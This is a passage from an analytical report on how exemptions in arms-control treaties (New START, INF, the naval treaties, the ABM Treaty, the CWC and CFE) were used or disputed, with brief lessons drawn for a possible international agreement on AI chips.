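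Making a nuclear bomber non-nuclear was more demanding. The owner had to alter every weapons bay that could carry nuclear arms and remove or alter every external attachment point for them. Nobody could then fly the aircraft until the other side had inspected it or the 20 days had passed. The treaty also barred the owner from converting it back.

Even then, the treaty limited the bomber, which now counted toward the joint cap of 75. Only types that had first entered service at an air base more than ten years earlier could become non-nuclear bombers. This rule kept both sides from building new nuclear-capable bombers and immediately counting them under the cap of 75.

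START I had stricter rules for submarines. To remove launch tubes from the count, a country had to cut out either the whole missile section or the tubes and the hull around them. The Congressional Research Service describes this as essentially destroying the submarine. The United States refitted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place, so each submarine still counted as carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads each.

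### Easier conversions under New START

New START made conversion much cheaper because a navy could remove a launch tube from the treaty's count by making it unable to launch a missile, without cutting the submarine open. The same submarine could have both converted and working tubes.

The United States used this rule to disable four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. Under START I, it would have had to give up three whole submarines, with 72 tubes in total, to remove that many. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons, which left 66 nuclear bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

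Other items left the count because the treaty gave them special treatment. These were 94 B-1 bombers, which no longer had a nuclear role, and the four refitted submarines, whose 96 tubes had counted under START I. The total for the United States was:

56 + 41 + 94 + 96 = 287

This equals 36 per cent of New START's limit of 800, more than twice the share that START I's test, training and converted items could add to its main limit. START I capped non-nuclear bombers as a group, while New START did not cap converted items at all. Whether they stayed out of nuclear use depended entirely on how well they were converted and on later checks.

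The parties agreed in advance on those checks for the four refitted submarines. The United States had to show each one to Russian inspectors within three years. Russia could then inspect the submarines up to six more times during the treaty, at most twice each, to confirm that nobody had restored the launch tubes.

### Russia's objection

By the treaty's deadline of 5 February 2018, the United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. On 27 February the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had reached this total partly by "unilaterally excluding" the 56 tubes and 41 bombers, TASS reported. Russia said it could not confirm that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Including all 97 would have raised the American total to 897, about 12 per cent over the limit.

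The dispute was over how the United States had disabled the tubes. The analyst Pavel Podvig wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) that, as he understood it, technicians had removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the covers shut. The United States could undo both steps, though perhaps not easily. By his account, the United States held that New START did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes still couldn't launch missiles.

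Both sides could cite the treaty's text. Its Protocol required the owner to carry out a conversion so that the other side "can confirm the results". If the method was ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration. But the Protocol did not say that the demonstration had to convince the other side, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the other side had no right to demand a different method.

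Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, and that a tube that could return to service should count as a non-deployed launcher. He suggested that the United States pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. He then found that the Protocol let the owner choose among several procedures, including removing the gas generators, and concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought. The American reading seems to fit the wording better. Russia's complaint was really about a weakness in the rule it had signed. Podvig recalled that Russia had earlier complained about the cost of START I's stricter procedures.

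The bombers are harder to judge because the U.S. Air Force did not publish what it had changed. Podvig guessed that this conversion was reversible too, and he thought no bomber conversion is truly irreversible. As he understood it, a nuclear bomber needs a socket that links the weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft, and inspectors would find it harder to verify that the equipment was gone.

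Russia also objected to how the United States treated four silos used for training at its missile bases. The United States had reported them as silo training launchers under START I. Under New START it called them "training silos" and left them out of its count, because they could not launch a missile and so, in its view, were not full-scale launchers. Podvig largely agreed but thought the United States should show why it had changed the label. The United States also had a new incentive to leave the silos out, since they had counted toward a separate limit of 60 under START I but would have counted toward the overall limit of 800 under New START.

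Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads back on converted bombers and submarines, according to Interfax. A rough calculation for the disputed items gives a lower figure of 1,268, counting eight warheads on each of 56 missiles (448) and 20 cruise missiles on each of 41 bombers (820). That is still large compared with the treaty limit of 1,550, although the treaty counted each bomber as only one warhead. The United States could also expand more simply by adding warheads to its deployed missiles, many of which carried fewer than they could hold. For this reason, Podvig thought the converted tubes did not matter much.

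The political damage was greater. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but did not issue one. In 2018 a senior Russian official, Vladimir Ermakov, said that Russia would discuss extending New START only once the United States fully complied again. Russia dropped that condition and agreed to the extension in February 2021, but its Foreign Ministry repeated the complaint that May, as The New Daily (2021) reported.

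Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) gives unsatisfactory implementation of "certain aspects of the Treaty" as one reason. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia lost its right to inspect the converted tubes, and the United States was no longer bound to keep them disabled. The American answer to the problem of reversibility had depended on inspections, so it ended with the treaty. An agreement that exempted AI chips after their owners had disabled the fast connections would need to settle beforehand whether anyone could switch those connections back on.

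## Why did the INF Treaty's exceptions for target missiles and drones cause disputes?

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so even a few missiles falsely labelled as exempt would have broken it. Each government therefore had reason to look closely at anything the other launched over such distances. START I and New START only capped missiles, so a country that abused an exemption could only add to a force that was already large and legal.

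The United States and Russia argued mainly about American target rockets, American armed drones, American missile-defence launchers in Europe and a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty had written exceptions for research rockets, interceptors and some test launches, but none for drones, so the dispute over drones was about what counted as a missile.

### The treaty's exceptions

The ban covered only ground-launched missiles for delivering weapons. Ships, submarines and aircraft could still carry missiles of the same ranges. As under START I, a single flight test or deployment as a weapon made every missile of that type count as a weapon. The main exceptions are in Article VII (Reagan Library, 1987).

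One of them exempted ballistic missiles developed and tested solely as interceptors, a rule that START I later repeated almost unchanged.

Both sides could also test sea-based and air-launched missiles from land. The launcher had to be fixed, located at a test site, used only for testing, and distinguishable from the launchers of banned missiles. The missile could not be one "to be used in a ground-based mode". This last condition depended on the owner's plans, which nobody could observe during a test.

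The exception for research boosters let each side launch rockets that might otherwise have counted as banned missiles. The launching side had to announce the date and place of each launch at least ten days ahead, but Article VII excluded the launch sites from inspection.

Another exception, in Article VI, let each side build a permitted ballistic missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile from the outside, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable. In return, for up to 13 years, the other side could continuously monitor the gates of a factory that assembled such missiles. The United States had this right at Votkinsk in Russia. The later complaints described in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* do not include this exception, perhaps because it came with such close monitoring.

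### Hera, a target made from an old missile

In the 1990s the U.S. Army was developing defences against shorter-range ballistic missiles and needed realistic targets. The U.S. Army Space and Strategic Defense Command's *TMD Extended Test Range Final EIS* (1994), an environmental study, proposed about 100 test flights between 1995 and roughly 2000, over distances of up to about 1,200 kilometres. The Army wanted some of the flights to be over land so it could recover and study the debris.

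A rocket that imitates a 1,000-kilometre missile has to fly about as far as one. The Army's target rocket, Hera, used the second and third stages of the Minuteman II, a retired American ICBM. Without the large first stage, Hera weighed about 10.8 tonnes and could fly 1,000 kilometres. Gennady Khromov, who had taken part in the INF negotiations, gave these figures in *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (armscontrol.ru, 2000). He argued that the Pentagon had developed a new intermediate-range missile, whether intentionally or not.

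The United States replied that Hera was a research booster, which the treaty explicitly allowed. It added that no target missile had ever carried a warhead, so none had become a weapon-delivery vehicle. The State Department restated this case in a 2017 fact sheet. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces most of the fact sheet.

The treaty set four conditions for boosters. Whether Hera met them depends partly on the list of launch sites the two sides exchanged in 1987. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* includes this list.

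| Condition | Facts about Hera | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing types of stage, different from those of the listed banned missiles | Modified Minuteman II stages | Yes, unless the changes created a new type |
| Only for research and development, to test objects other than the booster | Target for interceptors and sensors | Disputed |
| No more than 35 launchers for each side | 30 American launchers on the 1987 list | Yes, on the 1987 figures |
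| Fixed launchers, above ground, at declared sites | Planned sites included White Sands, which was on the 1987 list, and Fort Wingate, which was not | Depends on whether the United States later declared Fort Wingate |

The first condition caused a minor argument. Khromov wrote that Hera reportedly contained guidance parts from Pershing missiles, which the treaty had banned. But the condition applied only to stages, and the treaty's rules on destroying missiles let the owner remove the guidance parts first. The modifications to the Minuteman stages are better grounds for objection, because Article VII did not specify how much an owner could change a stage before it became a new type.

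The dispute was mainly about the second condition, which required the boosters to be used "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves". Khromov took "objects" to mean payloads that a booster carries into the upper atmosphere or space. Hera was itself the target, so in his view it did not qualify. The United States held that the object under test was the missile-defence system.

The American reading fits the clause's wording better. An interceptor is an object other than the booster, and the clause did not require the booster to carry it. Khromov was one of the negotiators, so his account of what they meant deserves some weight, but he cited no record of the talks.

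Russia could have put more emphasis on the words "only for research and development purposes". The Army's study described the flights as supporting "developmental and operational requirements" for planned defences. Early tests of a new interceptor are plainly development. Testing how well soldiers can use a finished system is less clearly research, and the clause did not specify where development ended.

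The treaty required each side to update its data every six months, so the United States could probably have met the fourth condition by adding Fort Wingate to the list of launch sites. The State Department said that all U.S. target launches met the conditions and that it had given Russia notifications and documents. Khromov did not mention the sites in his complaint.

The cap of 35 launchers limited the danger whichever reading was right. The United States destroyed 846 missiles under the treaty. Secretly arming one rocket on each launcher would have restored about 4 per cent of that number, and the armed rockets would have stood on exposed pads at known sites. The clause did not cap the number of rockets, so the United States could have stored more for reloading. But testing a Hera as a weapon even once would have made every Hera a banned missile.

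Khromov pointed out that the Army had other choices, including missiles with ranges under 500 kilometres, rockets launched from aircraft, and computer modelling. He suspected the Army had found these harder and more expensive. A stricter clause would have had a drawback, though, because shorter-range targets would not have given the Army the realistic tests it wanted.

### Armed drones

Russia also argued that American armed drones were banned cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relied on aerodynamic lift, as an aeroplane does, for most of its flight. It banned those that were launched from the ground, delivered weapons and had a range within the treaty's limits.

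Taken literally, this definition fits a large armed drone quite well. The drone has an engine, wings that keep it in the air, and nobody on board. It also takes off from the ground and carries weapons, and some American models could fly more than 500 kilometres.

The United States replied that the word "missile" in the treaty meant a one-way system. Its Predators, Reapers and other armed drones release their weapons, fly home and land, so it considered them aircraft. The State Department also noted that Russian companies were developing armed drones, which would have been hard to reconcile with Russia's reading if the drones had similar ranges.

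The Congressional Research Service further argued for the American side that a drone may not be "unmanned", because it has a pilot on the ground, and that it takes off like an aeroplane instead of leaving a separate launcher behind. The pilot argument is weak, since "unmanned" normally means that nobody is on board.

The treaty's rule on range better supports the United States' position. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel, measured from the launch point to the "point of impact". That describes something that crashes at the end of its flight, whereas a drone's owner expects it to land with fuel left.

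No clause exempted reusable aircraft, and the treaty's definition did not require a cruise missile to destroy itself. The United States instead relied on the ordinary meaning of "missile" and on the assumptions behind other clauses. Under that reading, a ground-launched drone that dives into its target would presumably have counted as a cruise missile, but a drone that could either attack this way or return to base would have been harder to classify.

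In 1987, the negotiators had little reason to settle this, because aircraft such as the Predator did not yet exist. The parties could have amended the treaty later, but did not agree on an amendment for drones. A chip agreement would probably face this problem sooner. A definition broad enough to cover future AI chips may also cover processors that nobody intended to limit, and their owners would then depend on an unwritten exemption.

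### Missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland

Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the U.S. Navy's missile-defence system. The United States began operating a site in Romania in May 2016 and planned another in Poland. Both were to fire the SM-3, an interceptor that the United States considered exempt because it had developed and tested the missile solely for interception.

Russia objected mainly to the launcher. Aegis ships use the Mk-41 launcher, which can fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty allowed Tomahawks at sea, but Russia saw a land-based launcher that could fire them as a way around the ban.

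The treaty's rules favoured the United States. They banned a launcher if one of its type had contained, launched or been tested with a banned ground-launched missile. A Tomahawk fired from a ship was not ground-launched, so the Mk-41's use at sea did not make it a banned launcher. The Congressional Research Service called the definitions "somewhat circular", because a missile became ground-launched by leaving a ground launcher, and the launcher became a banned type by firing such a missile. START I, by contrast, counted an empty silo because it could hold a missile.

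The United States also argued that the land-based launchers differed from those on ships, although they shared some structural parts. The land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. The American agreements with Romania and Poland also recorded that the sites were defensive.

Russia had no good way to check this. Some earlier arms agreements had required similar systems with different purposes to differ visibly in a way related to their function, such as lacking a part that a weapon would need. The INF Treaty had no such rule for these launchers. Without some way to see into the system, Russia had to rely "solely on an American promise", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*.

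The promise became less reassuring when the U.S. Congress asked what it would cost to convert existing missiles, including the SM-3, into medium-range nuclear weapons. Russia Matters predicted that Russian analysts would take the request as confirmation of their fears. The request did not break the treaty, but it showed that an exemption based on an item's purpose can be uncertain, because an interceptor could remain exempt while its owner studied how to turn it into a weapon.

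The American case seems right on the treaty's wording, but Russia had a fair reason to want proof. A chip restricted only by software would raise similar doubts, because an outsider could not tell by looking at it whether someone had removed the restriction.

### How the treaty measured range

The treaty measured the range of new ballistic missiles and new cruise missiles differently. A ballistic missile's range was the longest distance over which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far it had flown in tests.

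The INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles left a gap at the upper end of its range limits. A missile that had once flown more than 5,500 kilometres counted as an ICBM, which the treaty did not cover, even if all its later flights were shorter. American senators noticed this in 1988, and Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed that one long test would be enough. The State Department later qualified his answer. It said that if the long flight had used a different configuration, for example with fewer warheads, the version flown over shorter distances could count as a new and banned type. It did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

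The issue returned with Russia's RS-26. Russia flew the missile about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, then tested it twice over only 2,050 kilometres. Some analysts suspected that Russia had designed it for targets closer than an ICBM's. Others thought Russia made the shorter flights to test it against Russian missile-defence radars near the landing area. The United States did not declare the RS-26 a violation. If Russia meant it for shorter distances, it fits the definition of a loophole, although as an ICBM it would have counted towards Russia's limits under New START.

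### The 9M729 and the exception for test launchers

The most serious dispute was about the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the U.S. Director of National Intelligence, said he believed Russia had used the exception for test launchers to hide the missile's purpose.

First, according to Coats, Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal if the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

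The rules did not permit this combination. A missile intended for use on land could not qualify for the test-launcher exception, and the short flights did not reduce the missile's legal range. If Coats described the tests correctly, Russia broke the treaty, and the exception made the violation harder to recognise.

The violation was apparently hard to recognise for years. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of the tests since 2008 but at first had no reason to assume they were illegal, because Russia could have been developing a missile for ships or aircraft. American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. By the end of 2016 Russia had begun to deploy the missile, according to American press reports.

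Russia's use of the exception as a defence is poorly documented. In October 2014 a Russian article quoted an unnamed Defence Ministry source, who said that a cruise missile that had flown 2,600 kilometres the year before was a naval missile, tested from a ground platform to save money and make data easier to collect. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that Russian officials had offered this explanation in meetings with the United States. It also doubted that a single mislabelled test could explain an accusation based on several tests.

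Russia officially maintained that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. After the United States published the name 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but described it as an upgrade of a permitted one. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and reporters, and said that a larger warhead and guidance system accounted for the extra length. American officials stayed away, arguing that seeing a canister could not establish how far the missile flew.

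The United States did not publish its test data, so outsiders cannot fully check its account. NATO allies had access to American briefings and were at first less certain, but in December 2018 their foreign ministers concluded that the missile violated the treaty. According to Ukraine, Russia has since used the missile in war, launching it 23 times over 72 days in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reported that analysts had reviewed images of debris marked 9M729. The markings support Ukraine's claim but do not by themselves prove the missile's range.

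A chip agreement could be open to the same tactic if it judged each exempt activity separately. A chip owner might develop a banned training method in small permitted experiments and describe each one as ordinary research. Inspectors would need to compare records across sites and over several years to see the pattern.

### A commission that could not give a ruling

The INF Treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, where the two sides could discuss such disputes. Either side could call a meeting to resolve questions about compliance or agree on ways to make the treaty work better. But the treaty gave the commission no independent judge and no procedure for settling a question when the two governments disagreed.

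Russia first raised its complaints about target missiles and drones in the commission around 2000. The United States considered its answers sufficient, but Russia repeated the complaints in later years. The commission then did not meet until November 2016, when the United States called a meeting about the Russian missile. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part. A second meeting followed in December 2017, but neither meeting resolved anything.

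Under START I, a similar commission had worked out detailed rules for satellite rockets made from missiles. Both sides had accepted that the Start rocket existed and needed a rule. In the INF talks, Russia denied for years that it had the missile the United States complained about, so the INF commission had little to write rules about.

Inspections could not settle the facts either, because the right to conduct them had ended in May 2001, before the tests began. In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to demonstrate that the 9M729 could not fly a banned distance if the United States demonstrated in return that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and associated equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said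 an inspection would not let the United States confirm how far the missile could fly.

### The end of the treaty and of Russia's moratorium

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both sides suspended their participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States fired a modified Navy Tomahawk from a mobile ground launcher in California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2019), so the test would have been illegal three weeks earlier.

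The exceptions for target missiles and the argument about drones probably did little to end the treaty, which survived for almost two decades after Russia first complained about them. Russia pressed its complaints harder after the American accusation of 2014, which suggests that it was using them partly to counter that accusation. The exception for test launchers mattered more, because it may have given Russia several years to develop the 9M729 before the United States understood what it was seeing.

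Both governments also had reasons to leave the treaty that were unrelated to the exceptions. The treaty bound only the United States and the successor states of the Soviet Union, while China and other countries could build the missiles it banned. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, counts the treaty's bilateral structure and limited scope among its controversial features. In 2007 Russian Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to withdraw to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to all countries with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined.

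Trump cited China's absence from the treaty as well as Russia's violation when he announced the withdrawal. Russia resented NATO's expansion and the American missile-defence sites. A stricter exception would have made it harder for Russia to test the 9M729 in secret, but Russia could still have tested a naval version from a ship or left the treaty with six months' notice. Better drafting might have exposed the problem earlier, but it would not have removed the reasons for wanting the missiles.

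After the treaty ended, President Putin said Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of these ranges and invited the United States to do the same. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2024 the U.S. Army took Typhon, a ground-launched missile system, to the Philippines for exercises, and Russia warned that it would drop its moratorium.

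Russia ended its missile moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its Foreign Ministry cited American deployments in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, in a statement quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Ends Missile Moratorium, Blaming US Deployments in Europe and Pacific*. By then, no treaty stopped Russia or the United States from deploying missiles openly, so neither needed to describe one as a research rocket or a naval test.

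## How did exemptions in other arms agreements turn into loopholes?

Countries have used exemptions to get around arms limits mainly by designing new weapons to fall just below a threshold, or by claiming that a weapon has an exempt purpose or owner. New technology can also cause problems for treaty definitions years after the treaty is signed, as armed drones did for the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile.

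Disputes of these kinds arose under agreements on warships, missile-defence radars, toxic chemicals and tanks. A fifth agreement, on nuclear inspections, has an exemption for submarine fuel that worries many experts, although no country is known to have abused it.

### Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each country's carriers, and Japan's cap was 81,000 tons. But the treaty defined a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the cap.

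Japan designed the carrier Ryujo to fit this gap. The planned ship would have displaced about 7,900 tons, nearly 10 per cent of Japan's carrier allowance, without counting towards it. To save weight, the designers left out armour and planned only one hangar.

Other governments had noticed the gap too. President Herbert Hoover called it an "intentional or unintentional lapse" and said that some countries had designed or intended to build such ships, according to remarks published by The American Presidency Project. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, a sub-committee agreed to widen the definition of a carrier, according to an April 1930 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The new treaty defines a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of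 Naval Armament*).

The five countries signed the London treaty on 22 April 1930, almost a year before Japan launched Ryujo. The ship therefore counted toward Japan's naval limits after all, and Japan completed no others of its type. The loophole was probably easier to close because the governments were already renegotiating the limits and Japan had only just begun to build the ship.

Ryujo also turned out badly. During construction the navy doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48, so the builders put a second hangar on top of the first, which made the ship top-heavy. By 1936, repairs and strengthening had raised its weight to about 10,400 tons, which would have exceeded the old threshold anyway.

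The London definition also had a weakness, because it covered only ships designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft. A cruiser with a landing deck therefore counted as a cruiser, not a carrier. A 1936 treaty (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) replaced "exclusive" with "primarily". The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also uses "primarily" to define AI chips. The word covers more mixed-use items than "exclusively" does, but it leaves room to argue about which use is the main one.

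### Warships of 600 tons or less

The London treaty also limited the destroyers of the United States, Britain and Japan, but its Article 8 exempted all surface warships "of 600 tons (610 metric tons) standard displacement and under". Standard displacement is roughly the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel.

Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they were slow and lightly armed, with no torpedoes, a top speed of at most 20 knots, and at most four guns above 3 inches in calibre. Smaller ships were exempt without these conditions, presumably because the drafters thought such small ships could do little.

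Japan's Chidori-class torpedo boats weighed 535 tons, which made them small enough to be exempt. They still reached 30 knots and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, about half the armament of a full-sized Japanese destroyer. At 601 tons, either their speed or their torpedoes would have been enough to make them count toward the treaty's limits.

The navy planned 20 of these boats:

20 × 535 tons = 10,700 tons

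That was about 10 per cent of the 105,500 tons of destroyers that the treaty allowed Japan. Japan also did not have to tell the other countries about the exempt ships, because Article 10, which required a notice within a month of starting or finishing most smaller warships, did not cover them.

The boats were overloaded. Their weapons made up more than a fifth of their weight, and on 12 March 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm. Of its 113 crew, 13 survived. The navy fitted the class with smaller guns, removed half the torpedo tubes, added ballast and cancelled the remaining 16 boats. The design that replaced them weighed 840 tons and carried torpedoes, so it did not meet the exemption's terms.

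The 1936 treaty lowered the threshold from 600 tons to 100. A government that wanted to build a fast torpedo boat above that size had to announce it in a yearly programme and give the details at least four months before construction began. Governments also had to list slower and more lightly armed ships each year. But by then the negotiators had given up on limiting total tonnage, so the boats did not count against any allowance.

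Japan did not sign the 1936 treaty. Its delegation had walked out of the talks on 15 January, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the collapse of naval limitation showed how vulnerable a system is when it leaves out some countries and some kinds of weapon. Japan's small warships are an example of the weapons left out, but its departure did far more damage than a few torpedo boats could have.

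### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A missile defence that covers a whole country needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors. These radars take years to build and are hard to hide. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted radars as well as interceptors so that each side would have early notice if the other began building a nationwide defence.

Radars that warned of a missile attack had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The two sides also agreed to limit the power of large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. They exempted radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", which could stand anywhere and face in any direction.

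In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The radar was far from the border it faced and close to important missile bases. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation later that year, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

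No one could disprove the Soviet explanation from the hardware alone, because a radar that can follow a satellite can also follow a warhead. But Soviet officials knew the explanation was false. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He explained that its antenna faced inland to cover the north-eastern direction from which missiles might come.

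In public, the Soviet Union kept to its explanation and made accusations of its own. *Considerations on Issues Relating to "Violations" of the ABM Treaty*, another Soviet document in the National Security Archive, points to a new American radar outside American territory, at Thule in Greenland. The United States replied that it was modernising a warning station that predated the treaty.

The Soviet Union then tried to make the station match its label. It handed the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also offered to make it part of an international space centre and let American experts examine the equipment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Alternatively, the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar if both sides promised not to leave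 the ABM Treaty for an agreed period.

The United States rejected these offers. Even if an Academy scientist ran the radar for research, the armed forces could take it back at any time, and the antenna would still face the wrong way. In a statement of 31 August 1988, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1988), the United States demanded that the radar be dismantled and said that no START agreement was possible while it stood.

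Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament in 1989 that the station was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions. The exemption for space-tracking radars did not change, but the dispute had shown that neither side could expect the other to accept the exemption as cover for a warning radar where the treaty did not allow one.

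It took six years to get that far, even though the United States had satellite pictures and the treaty had clear rules on where radars could be and which way they could face. The drafters could have shortened the argument by applying similar rules to space-tracking radars, such as requiring each side to declare the site of each one before building it and to explain why it had to face a particular way.

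### Sedatives and the law-enforcement exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. This lets the convention cover new poisons without listing each one, but it also means that what the convention bans depends on which purposes it permits. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control".

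Police forces rely on this exception to use tear gas. In October 2002, after armed Chechen militants took more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theatre, Russian forces used something much stronger, pumping an aerosol of a powerful opioid into the building before storming it. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a U.S. State Department statement reported by LatestLY.

Opioids and anaesthetics act on the central nervous system. A dose that puts one person to sleep can stop another from breathing, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowded room inhales. Drugs and spraying equipment meant for rescuing hostages would also work in a war, so a government could develop a chemical weapon and describe the work as preparation for police operations.

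The United States suspected that some countries were doing this. In a report published by Iran Watch, the U.S. government named Iran and Russia and gave concern about their work as one reason for an American campaign to narrow the exception. The suspicion may be right, but the hostage rescue alone does not prove it.

The campaign was slow. The convention's executive council considered a draft decision in March 2020 and postponed it, according to slides by Dando (2020). Russia wanted a long study first, then agreed definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes", and then an amendment to the convention. A single vote against an amendment can block it, so Russia would have had a veto.

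The supporters went instead to the conference of all member states, where a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against is enough. Switzerland's representative said more than 50 countries submitted the draft (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*). The conference adopted it on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10. The OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention, had 193 members at the time (OPCW, 2021), so fewer than half voted in favour.

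The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) excludes spraying such drugs as an aerosol from what counts as law enforcement under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The decision did not affect tear gas, and hospitals could keep using the same drugs as medicines.

Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields, according to TASS. His complaint about scope is weak, because the decision restricted one way of using the drugs and left their ordinary uses alone. Chemists could also have evaded a list of banned drugs by making a slightly different one.

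His legal point is more serious. The conference adopted an interpretation without changing the text, and Russia can argue that it never agreed to that interpretation. The State Department said the vote had effectively ended the exemption, but that is true only for countries that accept the interpretation. The decision mainly did political harm to Russia, whose conduct had prompted it.

### Tanks that belonged to the navy

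The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The 22 countries of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. Under Article III, all such equipment in the area counted toward the limits except for listed categories, such as weapons awaiting export and vehicles held by internal security forces.

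The list did not mention navies, but the governments had agreed before the talks not to negotiate about naval forces. The Soviet Union used this to argue that the treaty did not cover equipment under naval command, including the tanks of its coastal defence units and its naval infantry, which lands from ships. It had moved some army equipment to naval command, so its argument could have exempted that equipment from the limits even though little more than the paperwork had changed.

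NATO governments rejected the Soviet reading. The British minister Douglas Hogg said in a parliamentary answer on 15 March 1991 that Britain did not accept the exclusion of equipment "resubordinated to naval command" (Hansard, 1991). The Western reading seems better, because Article III counted equipment by type and place and made no general exception based on who owned it. The Soviet reading would also have let any party remove a whole division from the count without moving its tanks.

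The Soviet military resisted a compromise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that President Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington in May 1991 with orders to solve the problem. By this account, Moiseyev's American counterpart suggested moving the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, where the exception for internal security forces would cover them. The move would have replaced a doubtful exemption with one actually in the treaty, but the divisions would have been just as useful in a war.

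The two sides settled the matter differently. In the Soviet Union's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued on 14 June, the Soviet Union accepted these caps on the disputed forces:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | – | 1,701 | – |

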